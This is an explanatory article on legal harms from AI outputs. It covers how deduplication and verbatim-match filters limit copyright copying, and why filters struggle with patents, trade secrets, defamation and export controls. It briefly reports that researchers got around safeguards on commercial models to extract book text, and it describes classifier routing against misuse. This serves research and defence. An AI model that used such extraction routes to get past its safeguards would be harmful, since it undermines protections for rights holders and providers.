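# Legal harms from AI outputs that copyright filters do not catch

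## How do deduplication and verbatim-match filters work?

Providers, the companies that run large language models, can face legal action over what their models write, and copyright has drawn most of the attention so far. They rely on two main tools against copying. Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, so that the model is less likely to memorize them. A verbatim-match filter compares each answer with a stored collection of text and blocks or rewrites the answer when too long a passage matches.

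An answer that copies nothing can still break the law. It can describe a design that infringes a patent when someone builds it, disclose a company's trade secret, accuse a named person of a crime that never happened, or give a foreign national export-controlled technical information. But filters against copying are the best-developed output safeguards (measures a provider applies when a model answers), and how they work explains much about what could work against these other harms.

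### What a model memorises

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next in the text slightly more probable each time. When the model answers, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats.

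Most of what a model's weights retain is general, such as grammar, facts and styles, but they also retain some passages whole. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training data exactly or nearly so. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes it from extraction, which happens when the model outputs the passage. A model may have memorised text that no ordinary prompt makes it output.

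A long match is good evidence of memorisation because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model has not memorised a particular run of 50 tokens and gives each token a 50% chance, the chance of producing the whole run is about one in a quadrillion. If it has memorised the run and gives each token a 99% chance, the chance is about 60%. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 English words, before they call it extraction.

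Shorter matches can occur without any copying. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages the model could not have seen. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced the unseen passages about 24% as often as the seen ones, because they were predictable. At 50 tokens, it almost never reproduced the unseen passages. Filter designers face the same tradeoff when they set a minimum match length, since a short minimum catches everyday phrases and a long one lets real copying through.

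### Removing duplicates before training

Web text contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence about wedding design that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models trained on such collections copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. Training on deduplicated data cut that rate about tenfold without making the models worse at predicting text.

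Their exact-match method looks for any run of 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes the extra copy. Comparing every document with every other would take far too long, so the program builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list reads a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Entries that begin with the same string are next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are here, so a single pass down the list finds every repeat. The method marked 7.18% of tokens in C4 as duplicates, and 19.4% in a collection of news articles.

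Approximate deduplication finds pages that differ by a few words, such as an airline advertisement that a website regenerates for each pair of cities. It treats each document as a set of five-word sequences and measures the overlap between sets *A* and *B* by the Jaccard index, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, which is the number of sequences in both documents divided by the number in either. MinHash estimates the index from a short numerical signature of each document. Lee and colleagues then compared each suspected pair of duplicates directly.

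Repeated text is memorised more because each further copy pushes the model's weights further in the same direction. *Merlin* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing a roughly logarithmic relation, in which each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds about the same amount of memorisation. Model size also affects memorisation. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a model with one billion weights reproduced less of its training text than one with three billion.

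Deduplication can miss near-copies, which can affect a model almost as much as exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token passages in a set of books, trained a small model on the books, and scored how well a test could tell the planted passages from similar ones not used in training. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test scored 0.90 for ten exact copies of a passage, 0.87 for ten copies with four tokens changed in each, and 0.59 for a single copy. Scattered changes like these can break up every shared run of 50 tokens, leaving exact deduplication with nothing to delete. Approximate deduplication usually compares whole documents, so it can easily miss a passage shared by many otherwise different documents.

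The other gap in deduplication is text that occurs only once, because there is no duplicate to remove. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the complete training data of three open models for matches with the models' output. When one of them, Comma, wrote without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens that occurs exactly once in the data. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a family of models built for studying memorisation, recommends diluting sensitive text in a larger body of data and placing it early in training, but warns that dilution may not remove the problem entirely.

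### Checking an answer against stored text

Some memorised text always remains, so providers also check outputs. A verbatim-match filter first removes trivial differences, such as those in capitalisation, spacing and punctuation. It then splits the output into overlapping sequences of fixed length, called n-grams. With a length of four letters, "abcdef" yields abcd, bcde and cdef. The filter looks up each sequence in its reference list, a stored set of items. If all three are there, it joins them into one match of six letters. In general, *k* consecutive hits of length *n* make a match of length *n* + *k* − 1.

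The lookup has to be fast, because a provider may need to check every answer against billions of sequences. A full index is fast enough and can also show which document a match came from, but it is large. The one that Barmina and colleagues built for a training set of about six trillion tokens takes up 52 terabytes. A Bloom filter is far smaller, because it stores only bits derived from the text.

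A Bloom filter checks whether a sequence of text is in a stored collection. It never misses a stored sequence, but it occasionally flags one that was not stored. A small filter might start as a row of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, each holding a 0. Two hash functions, formulas that turn any text into a fixed but random-looking number, assign two positions to every sequence. If abcd gets 2 and 7, and bcde gets 4 and 7, storing both means writing a 1 at positions 2, 4 and 7. If mnop gets 2 and 5, it cannot be in the collection, because position 5 still holds a 0. But if wxyz gets 2 and 4, the filter reports a false match, because both positions hold a 1. A longer row makes such errors rarer.

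*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that a Bloom filter for all the 10-token sequences in an 800-gigabyte training set took only 40.5 gigabytes. A filter limited to the sequences that occurred more than once, which a model is most likely to have memorised, took 1.6 gigabytes.

After a match, the filter can block the answer, have it rewritten, or abstain by giving the user a short refusal. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree, a finer-grained form of blocking that checks each token before the model outputs it. If the next token would complete a stored sequence, the model has to choose another.

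The best-known early filter in a commercial product belongs to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Users could choose to suppress suggestions that matched public code, and in 2022 the filter applied to overlaps of about 150 characters. Some providers also make using such a filter a condition of their copyright indemnities. Ippolito and colleagues found that memorised content got past Copilot's filter in altered form. Models using MemFree, which blocks every exact match in its list, also still produced text that a reader would take for nearly the same passage. When the researchers counted close variants as well as exact copies, the number of memorised examples rose, in the worst case doubling. They warned that this looser measure could both miss copies and flag text that was not copied. This is a problem for any filter built on it, because a looser match also catches more lawful text.

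### Rewriting, steering and predicting

Later designs try to remove copied text while keeping the answer useful. BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, looks up the answer's 25-character sequences in a Bloom filter and joins neighbouring matches into quotes. If any quote exceeds a set length, the system prompts a second model with the answer and the long quotes to rephrase them. It then checks the new version and repeats the process a limited number of times. If a long quote still remains, the system can decline to answer.

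For the test, the researchers further trained a model on two sets of news articles to make it copy heavily, then gave it the openings of those articles to continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a quote longer than 50 or 100 characters.

| Safeguard | New York Times articles, over 50 | over 100 | CNN and Daily Mail articles, over 50 | over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 20.0 | 58.3 | 22.7 |
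| Instruction not to copy | 63.7 | 20.0 | 57.2 | 19.1 |
| MemFree | 33.4 | 0.7 | 24.1 | 2.9 |
| BloomScrub | 10.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| BloomScrub with abstention | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Telling the model not to copy had almost no effect. BloomScrub with abstention is guaranteed to catch exact quotes from the articles on its list, because a Bloom filter cannot miss a stored sequence, but the guarantee covers nothing else. Zhang and colleagues call removing such quotes necessary but insufficient, because paraphrase and other non-literal copying remain open problems. Some quotes that survived rewriting were harmless. One was the name "Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long and has no good paraphrase. A strict length limit would suppress it and so raise the false-positive rate, the share of lawful outputs that a safeguard wrongly flags.

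*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects possible copying without a reference list. It runs a capable model, whose training data may include copyrighted books, alongside a smaller "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. Where the capable model has memorised a passage, it puts nearly all its probability on a single next token, while the safe model, which was not trained on the passage, spreads its probability more widely. A large gap between the two models' probabilities suggests that copying may be under way.

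At each token the method looks for the probabilities *p* that stay as close as possible to the capable model's, *p*ᵣ, without straying further than a fixed budget from the safe model's, *p*ₛ. It measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*)/*p*ₛ(*y*)], summed over all possible next tokens *y*, which is zero when the two agree. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

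*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*ₛ(*y*)^*w* · *p*ᵣ(*y*)^(1 − *w*)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the budget tightens. Suppose that the capable model assigns the memorised token a probability of 0.99, the safe model assigns it 0.10, and only one other token is possible. With *w* at one half, the blend assigns it 0.77. Over fifty such tokens in a row, that reduction lowers the chance of reproducing the whole run from about 60% to about two in a million.

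The per-token budgets add up to a cap for the whole answer. Unused budget from harmless tokens carries over to later ones. If the prompt itself looks memorised, such as the first line of a famous novel, the budget starts smaller, because copying tends to begin early in an answer.

He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and measured how much it reduced the difference in copying between the two models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the capable model, at settings that removed at least three quarters of that difference, 53% of the factual statements in generated biographies were accurate, compared with 37% for MemFree and 9% for the safe model alone. Generation ran about 1.1 times slower. The mathematical guarantee limits the distance from the safe model, but that distance is only a proxy for copying. If an openly licensed web page quotes a novel at length, the safe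 model may have learned the quotation too, in which case the two models would differ little on that passage. The method also needs the full list of next-token probabilities, which a provider has but an outside customer usually lacks.

Another approach is to predict problems before the model writes anything. A classifier is a model trained to sort prompts or outputs into categories, such as permitted and forbidden. It returns a score, and the provider chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but also blocks more good ones. Retrieval supplies a system with relevant text from stored documents. A program converts the prompt and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the prompt's.

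*ISACL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether a model's continuation will copy copyrighted text. It uses the numbers inside the model after it has processed the prompt, along with passages retrieved from a store of copyrighted text. The classifier was right in about 92% to 95% of cases, but the researchers had dropped the ambiguous middle cases from their data, so everyday accuracy is probably lower. It also did worse on paraphrase than on literal copying.

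### How much text still comes through

These are research systems, and providers say little about the filters they run. The best evidence on commercial models comes from *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, the researchers gave four models the opening words of a book, asked them to continue, and counted only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, and the researchers did not have to circumvent safeguards for either. They did have to for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then reproduced 95.8% of the book, and for GPT-4.1, which reproduced 4.0%.

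Those results are the extremes, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly picked books that an open model was known to have memorised heavily. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the providers. The danger depends partly on what extraction costs, and The Decoder reported that the attempts on this novel cost between $1.37 and about $120. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, three months after warning the companies, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

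When Barmina and colleagues gave their open models everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of the outputs contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training data. The share rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% when the sentences were close in subject to the training data, and to between 9.0% and 13.6% when the prompt was the first 50 tokens of an actual training document. These were base models, without a filter or the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the figures are better evidence of how the prompt affects copying than of how often any product on sale copies.

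*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported that commercial models could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a book after some further training on other books. Cooper, who also co-wrote the study of commercial models, objects that this measure counts matches of only five words, pools them over a hundred attempts for each excerpt, and lacks a comparison with text that the models had never seen. The objection is a convincing reason to doubt the percentage, but it does not undermine the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words and which Cooper accepts as genuine.

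Courts have begun to draw on such evidence. In a case between the music-rights society GEMA and OpenAI, a German court found that both text memorised inside the model and text in its output can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. In two American cases, judges held that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had presented no compelling evidence that the models reproduced their works.

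### What the tools take for granted

Deduplication compares a body of text with itself. Copilot's filter compares a suggestion with public code, and BloomScrub compares an answer with the articles the provider has loaded. Anchored Decoding keeps no list of protected text, but it requires someone to first separate openly licensed text from the rest, and it also suppresses particular sequences of tokens. All of these tools treat protected material as a string of text, and they need either a copy of it or a collection known to be free of it for comparison.

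The assumption is reasonable for copyright, because American law protects an author's expression of a fact but not the fact itself. Developers of the newer tools even count preserving facts as a success. After BloomScrub rewrote the answers based on New York Times articles, the system scored 47.8% on factual questions about the articles, compared with 47.9% before. The same rewriting would preserve a secret formula or a false accusation in different words. To stop that, a provider would need to know whether the formula is still secret or the accusation is true, and that information is not in any passage a filter could match.

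## What must a filter know to recognise other legal harms?

ChatGPT once generated a false statement that a court had found Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, suggest that the model associated his name with trade secrets because he writes academic articles about them. The accusation may not have appeared in the training data, so a filter that compares answers with stored text might have found no match. The same sentence would have been lawful if the accusation had been true.

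Legal comparisons of AI outputs tend to focus on who would be liable. Henderson and colleagues pair test scenarios with laws on defamation, terrorism, money laundering and personal injury, and find that the legal analysis depends closely on how a system works. Garon's *The Revolution Will Be Digitized* surveys intellectual property law for businesses that adopt generative AI. Geddes's *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms* (2024) traces responsibility for a copied book from whoever assembled the training data to the user who typed the prompt. An engineer building a filter must instead start by working out what information it would need to tell an unlawful answer from a lawful one.

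### Five questions about a prohibition

1. Is there a reference list of what the law protects or forbids?
2. May the filter's operator hold that list?
3. Does the output alone show the violation?
4. Does it matter who receives the output?
5. Does it matter what is true in the world, or what the provider knew?

The reference lists available to a filter differ by type of harm. The US government publishes every patent it grants, and a provider can assemble a large collection of books and articles. Export rules also include lists, but these describe categories of technology, so a filter would have to determine whether an answer falls within a category. Trade secrets have no public list. A provider can add to a list of false accusations only when it receives a notice, which is a message telling it that a specific output is unlawful.

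Some lists of material to filter exist but are risky to share. Under *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, title 18 of the US Code, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. If a manufacturer sent its formulas to every AI company for filtering, more people could leak them, and the manufacturer might struggle to show that its measures were reasonable. A collection of export-controlled documents would itself be subject to export controls, so the AI provider would have to restrict which employees could open it.

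A filter is much more accurate when the output alone shows the violation. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) measured a comparable difference in software security, using a program that scans for security faults in servers that connect AI models to outside tools. When a narrow pattern in the code defined the fault, 79% to 93% of the scanner's alerts were correct, compared with only 17% to 24% when the fault depended on how the software later used a value.

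Patent infringement resembles the harder group. The US patent statute, in *§ 271. Infringement of patent*, prohibits making, using, selling or importing a patented invention without authority, so an answer that describes a patented valve usually involves no infringement until someone makes the valve. The University of Iowa's *Claim Construction and Infringement* explains that the "patented invention" is the claimed invention. A filter would therefore have to interpret the terms of the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell.

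Whether an output breaks export rules can depend on who receives it. The State Department's arms rules (ITAR) restrict "technical data", while the Commerce Department's rules for items with civilian and military uses (EAR) restrict "technology", except where the State Department has exclusive control. Controlled technical information covers both. Under *§ 734.13 Export*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* includes written exchanges. The same chatbot answer could therefore be lawful for one engineer to receive but unlawful for a colleague at the next desk who is a foreign person.

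Recognising trade secret violations also requires knowing how the information was obtained, which the text alone does not show. Trade secret law allows independent derivation and reverse engineering, so a company may lawfully use a rival's secret formula if it worked the formula out for itself. But disclosing the same formula can be unlawful if it came from an employee who broke a duty of secrecy and the person disclosing it knew, or had reason to know, of the breach.

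The table applies the questions to the main bodies of US law.

| Law | What it prohibits | Reference list? | May the operator hold it? | Visible in the output alone? | Recipient matters? | Outside facts or knowledge matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying protected expression without permission | Partial: works the provider has collected | Usually | Often, for near-exact copies | Sometimes, through the use they make of it | Yes: licences, fair use |
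| Patents | Making, using, selling or importing a patented invention without permission | Yes: published patents | Yes | Rarely | Yes: what they do with it, and where | Yes: whether the patent is in force; knowledge, for some indirect liability |
| Trade secrets | Wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using another's secret | No public list | Only with the owner's cooperation | No | Yes: some people have permission | Yes: whether it is still secret, how it got out, what the provider had reason to know |
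| Defamation | Publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation | Only statements already reported | Yes | No: falsity lies outside the text | Slightly: someone other than the subject must receive it | Yes: truth, and the provider's degree of fault |
| Export controls | Releasing controlled technical information abroad or to a foreign person without a required licence | Categories, not passages | Categories yes, controlled documents with restrictions | Partly: the subject may be clear | Yes: nationality and location | Yes: whether the information is already public |

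Text matching works better for copyright than for the other laws, but it is still an imperfect test. The owner's right to reproduce a work, in *§ 106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*, has exceptions, including fair use. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that a researcher who generates a copy for non-commercial analysis might be protected where a company selling the same output would face liability. Infringement is also harder to identify when the work is not copied outright. Courts ask whether an ordinary observer would find two works "substantially similar", and Geddes describes how they struggle to separate protected expression from unprotected ideas, especially in images.

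Patents have the best reference list in the table, and providers may copy it freely, but it does not settle whether anyone has infringed a patent. Having the right documents is therefore a poor guide to whether a filter will work. For most of these laws, the missing information is about people and events, and a provider would have to get it from the user, the rights holder or an outside record.

### How often a flag is right

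Engineers judge a safeguard by its detection rate and precision as well as its false-positive rate. The detection rate is the share of unlawful outputs that the safeguard flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unlawful. Because unlawful outputs are rare, a filter can have a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate but still have very low precision.

Suppose a provider serves 10 million answers a day and 1 in 100,000, or 100 a day, is unlawful. (This rate is illustrative, and the true rate would differ for each law.) A filter with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of the unlawful answers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 lawful ones. Only 95 of the roughly 10,095 flagged answers, or 0.9%, are unlawful, so users lose about 105 lawful answers for every unlawful one the filter stops.

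*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of answers that are unlawful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

Accuracy, the share of all answers that a filter sorts correctly, does not show the problem. The filter in the example is 99.9% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

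Precision reaches 50% only when *d*/*f*, the ratio of the two rates, is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, calculates that at a 1% base rate the tool must be 99 times as likely to flag a true case as a false one. The filter in the example exceeds that, with a ratio of 950. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need a ratio of 99,999. With the same detection rate, it could then wrongly flag no more than about one lawful answer in 105,000.

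A more practical remedy is to check fewer answers. A defamation filter could run only on answers that link a named person to wrongdoing, and an export filter only on answers about military or other sensitive technology. Suppose such a rule selects 1% of the day's answers, including 80 of the 100 unlawful ones.

| Answers checked | Unlawful among them | False-positive rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
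|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Risky 100,000 | 80 | 0.1% | 76 | about 100 | 43% |
| Risky 100,000 | 80 | 1% | 76 | about 1,000 | 7% |

Precision rises from under 1% to 43%, but the filter now misses 24 unlawful answers instead of 5, because 20 of the 24 fall outside the subset. The last row covers the case where the improvement is smaller. This may happen in practice because lawful answers in a risky subset look more like unlawful ones. For example, an accurate report of a conviction reads much like an invented one.

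*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. When 2% of cases were attacks, one detector's precision was 11.7% if the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all deliberately hard to tell from attacks. On a mixture of the two, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little without a description of the lawful answers in the test.

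The detection rate is even harder to establish in live use. In the example, the filter misses 5 unlawful answers among the nearly 10 million it lets through, so a reviewer would have to read about two million of those to find one. Testers have to build a collection of unlawful answers instead, and for most of these laws that means asking lawyers to label cases on which courts might disagree. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that evaluations should assess whether AI systems uphold legal rules, not just how well they perform legal tasks.

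### Blocking, routing and logging

The precision a filter needs depends on what the provider does with a flagged answer. The provider can block the answer, send it to a slower and better check before the user receives it, or deliver it and log it for later review.

The large developers already use routing against weapons-related and cybersecurity misuse. *Exstill* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguard against biological misuse, which runs a fast topic classifier and then a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system in which one classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% of traffic to a second, which uses three times as much compute. The second classifier accounts for only about 23% of the system's total compute. Because a flag at the first stage leads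 to another check rather than a refusal, the first stage can tolerate many false positives.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test of a similar design on prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The first stage was a probe, a small classifier that reuses numbers the main model has already computed. The system accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and passed the uncertain cases to a language model. The language model ran on less than 10% of prompts, yet the combined system missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used roughly a fiftieth of the compute needed to run the language model on every prompt.

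Anthropic's later version of its weapons filter, which also uses probes, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier system. At the same rate, a legal filter checking 10 million answers a day would flag 5,000 of them. If only 100 of the 10 million were unlawful, at least 98% of the flags would be wrong.

Routing could cut that number sharply. Suppose the 10,095 flags from the first filter go to a slower second check that confirms 90% of the unlawful answers and wrongly confirms 1% of the lawful ones. It would confirm about 86 unlawful answers and 100 lawful ones, a precision of 46%. But this assumes the second check has information the first lacked. A larger model given the same text is no better at determining whether a formula is still secret. For legal harms, the second check would probably have to look something up, such as a court record, a patent's status or the user's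 export authorisation.

Human reviewers can check only a limited number of flags. At three minutes per flag, reviewing all 10,095 would take 63 people one eight-hour day. Reviewing the 186 or so that remain after the second check would take one person a little over a day.

How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on how people respond to it. A group of academics warned that scanning private messages across the European Union would produce "millions of errors every day". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* questioned the basis for that estimate and compared scanning with radar guns and airport security, where procedures keep false alarms from harming innocent people. The point about procedures is fair, but the Centre's other example, PhotoDNA, is less helpful here. PhotoDNA compares images with a list of known illegal ones, and providers have no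 comparable list for secrets and false accusations.

When a filter intervenes also matters. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes that a defence against fraud should count as successful only if it stops the victim before the harmful act. By that standard, logging does not help with a deemed export, which is complete once the foreign person has received the information. Logging is more useful against defamation, because a reviewer can stop a false accusation from reaching the next user, and against patent infringement, because months may pass between an answer and a product. But logs can also become evidence against the provider. Trade secret liability can depend on what a company had reason to know, so a provider that records thousands of flags and reviews none of them may be worse off in court than one that kept no log.

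## Can outputs be screened for patent infringement?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. It protects the invention however anyone words it, so a program, a drawing and a page of instructions can describe the same patented method without sharing a phrase with the patent or with one another. Patents are public, and a provider could compare every answer with all of them, but a search for matching wording could miss a patented invention.

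It also makes little difference whether the model copied the idea. Copyright infringement requires copying, but *Patent Law Revisionism at the Supreme Court?* (Sichelman, 2013) describes direct patent infringement as effectively strict liability, so an infringer's knowledge and intent are irrelevant. Someone who independently invents the same thing a week after the patent application usually still infringes. The main exception in US law protects businesses that were using the invention commercially at least a year before the application.

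### Every element must be present

Each patent claim lists elements, which are the parts of a device or the steps of a method. Under the all-elements rule, a product or process infringes a patent only if it includes every element of at least one claim. In a 1972 decision quoted in the law firm Klarquist's digest of patent cases, the Supreme Court wrote that a patent on a combination of parts protects only against "the operable assembly of the whole".

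Suppose a patent contains this invented claim:

> A method of watering a plot, comprising:
> (a) receiving a moisture measurement from each of several sensors;
> (b) discarding any measurement that differs from the median by more than a threshold;
> (c) calculating an average of the remaining measurements, with greater weight on newer sensors; and
> (d) opening a valve for a period proportional to the shortfall of that average below a target.

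A user who has never seen the patent asks a model for a program to water a greenhouse bed, and the model writes this Python function:

```python
def tend_bed(probes, tap, goal=40):
    wet = [(p.read(), p.age) for p in probes]
    mid = sorted(w for w, _ in wet)[len(wet) // 2]
    ok = [(w, 1 / (1 + a)) for w, a in wet if abs(w - mid) <= 10]
    level = sum(w * k for w, k in ok) / sum(k for _, k in ok)
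    tap.run(seconds=30 * max(0, goal - level))
```

The function and the patent claim have no phrase in common, so a verbatim-match filter would find nothing. A patent lawyer would compare them using a claim chart, which sets each element of the claim beside the matching part of the product. The chart below traces one run of the function with three probes. The first probe is new, the second is a year old, and the third is a year old and faulty.

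| Step in the patent claim | What the function does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Receive measurements | Reads each probe | 30, 36 and 90 |
| (b) Discard outliers | Drops readings more than 10 points from the middle one | 36 is the middle reading, so 90 goes |
| (c) Weight newer sensors more | Gives the new probe a weight of 1 and the year-old one a weight of ½ | Average of 32 |
| (d) Open the valve in proportion to the shortfall | Runs the tap for 30 seconds per point below 40 | 240 seconds |

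The function performs all four steps. Deleting the condition `if abs(w - mid) <= 10` makes it keep every reading, which removes step (b), so running the function no longer performs the claimed method. The two versions are nearly identical as text, so any measure of textual similarity would treat them alike. Adding code does not have this effect, because "comprising" in a patent claim means "including at least". A version that also emailed the gardener would still perform the method.

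Infringement is open to argument even in this small example. With four probes, the function takes the higher of the two middle readings, although a median is normally their average. A court would have to decide whether the higher reading counts as "the median". If it decided against the patent owner, the owner could still argue infringement under the doctrine of equivalents, which says a substitute can satisfy a claim element if the difference between them is insubstantial.

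### From an answer to an infringement

Writing the function doesn't carry out the patented watering method. Under 35 U.S.C. § 271(a), infringement begins when a gardener in the United States uses the method by connecting the function to probes and a tap, even if the gardener has never heard of the patent. A gardener who did the same in Mexico wouldn't infringe the US patent.

The provider has only described the method, and paragraph (a) does not prohibit describing one. But the provider could infringe if its own computers carry out the steps. Coding agents run many of the programs they write, and some patent claims cover purely computational methods, such as a way of compressing video. A court might then treat the provider, the user or both as having used the method, and not knowing about the patent would not be a defense for either.

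No court appears to have decided whether a language model's answer infringes a patent or induces someone else to infringe one, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other products. For providers, the most important cases concern inducement. Section 271(b) makes anyone who "actively induces infringement" liable as an infringer. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, someone must directly infringe, the inducer must know that the induced acts infringe, and the inducer must take active steps to encourage them.

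The need for a direct infringer comes from the all-elements rule. In *Limelight Networks, Inc. v. Akamai Technologies, Inc.* (2014), a company carried out some steps of a patented method for delivering web content and left another to its customers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company could not be liable for inducement if nobody had directly infringed. If the gardener runs only the version of the function without step (b), and that version has no equivalent step, the provider has not induced infringement either.

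The knowledge requirement comes from a case in which a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. Jones Day's *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) summarises the Supreme Court's 8–1 ruling that an inducer must know that the acts it induces constitute patent infringement. Wilful blindness can take the place of that knowledge, but carelessness cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) gives the two parts of wilful blindness: the defendant believes there is a high probability that a patent exists, and deliberately avoids finding out. The Hong Kong manufacturer met both conditions.

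A provider rarely knows that a particular answer will lead a user to infringe a patent, because no employee reads the answer before the user does. The patent may well be in the model's training data, but a court would need much more than that to find that the company knew the gardener's watering would infringe.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court clarified what counts as encouraging patent infringement. Amarin, which makes the heart drug Vascepa, had a patent on one of the drug's uses. Hikma sold a generic version with a "skinny label" that left out that use, but Amarin argued that the label and other statements would still lead doctors to prescribe the generic for it. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the appeals court let the case proceed because it focused on whether doctors could read the statements as instructions to infringe. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, reasoning that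 the key question is whether the defendant "actively encouraged infringement through its statements", not merely how others may understand them (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Reinforces Pleading Standards For Active Inducement Of Patent Infringement*, 2026).

The ruling helps providers considerably, because almost any useful technical answer can be read as instructions, and the appeals court's approach would have left many providers open to suit. *High Court 'Skinny Label' Ruling Is No Generic Drug Free-for-All*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, argues that the decision extends beyond drug labels and protects routine commercial activity, though courts will have to draw the line case by case. Cooley notes that the Supreme Court left open the possibility of implicit inducement. A company that advertised its coding agent as a cheap way to clone a rival's patented product would be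 in a much weaker position than one that sold a general assistant.

Section 271(c) covers anyone who sells a component of a patented machine, or a material or apparatus for carrying out a patented process, knowing that it is specially made for infringement. It exempts ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses. A general-purpose model has many such uses, but a court might instead focus on the function the model generated, which has little use beyond watering beds in the patented way.

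It's also uncertain whether generated code is a component. In *Microsoft Corp v. AT&T Corp* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted that word in a neighbouring paragraph about exports. It compared software in the abstract to a blueprint, which explains how to build a device but is not part of it. It held that a copy that a computer can run could be a component. By that reasoning, an explanation of the method is probably safe, but a file ready to install is less clearly safe.

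Section 271(g) concerns products made by a patented process. Suppose a factory abroad follows a model's instructions for making a dye, using a process patented in the United States. Anyone who imports the dye into the United States infringes, unless later processing has materially changed it or it has become a trivial part of another product. In Bayer v. Housey (2003), the appeals court for patent cases limited the provision to physical goods. A model's answer is information, so it falls outside the provision even if a patented process produced it.

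European law differs for both users and providers. The Unified Patent Court Agreement, which most EU countries have joined, exempts private, non-commercial use, so a hobby gardener would be safe. But it also prohibits supplying the means to carry out an essential element of an invention when the supplier knows, or should have known, that those means are suitable and intended for that purpose. "Should have known" is easier to prove than the knowledge that *Global-Tech* requires, although it's an open question whether a chatbot's instructions count as means.

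### Comparing shapes, molecules and sequences

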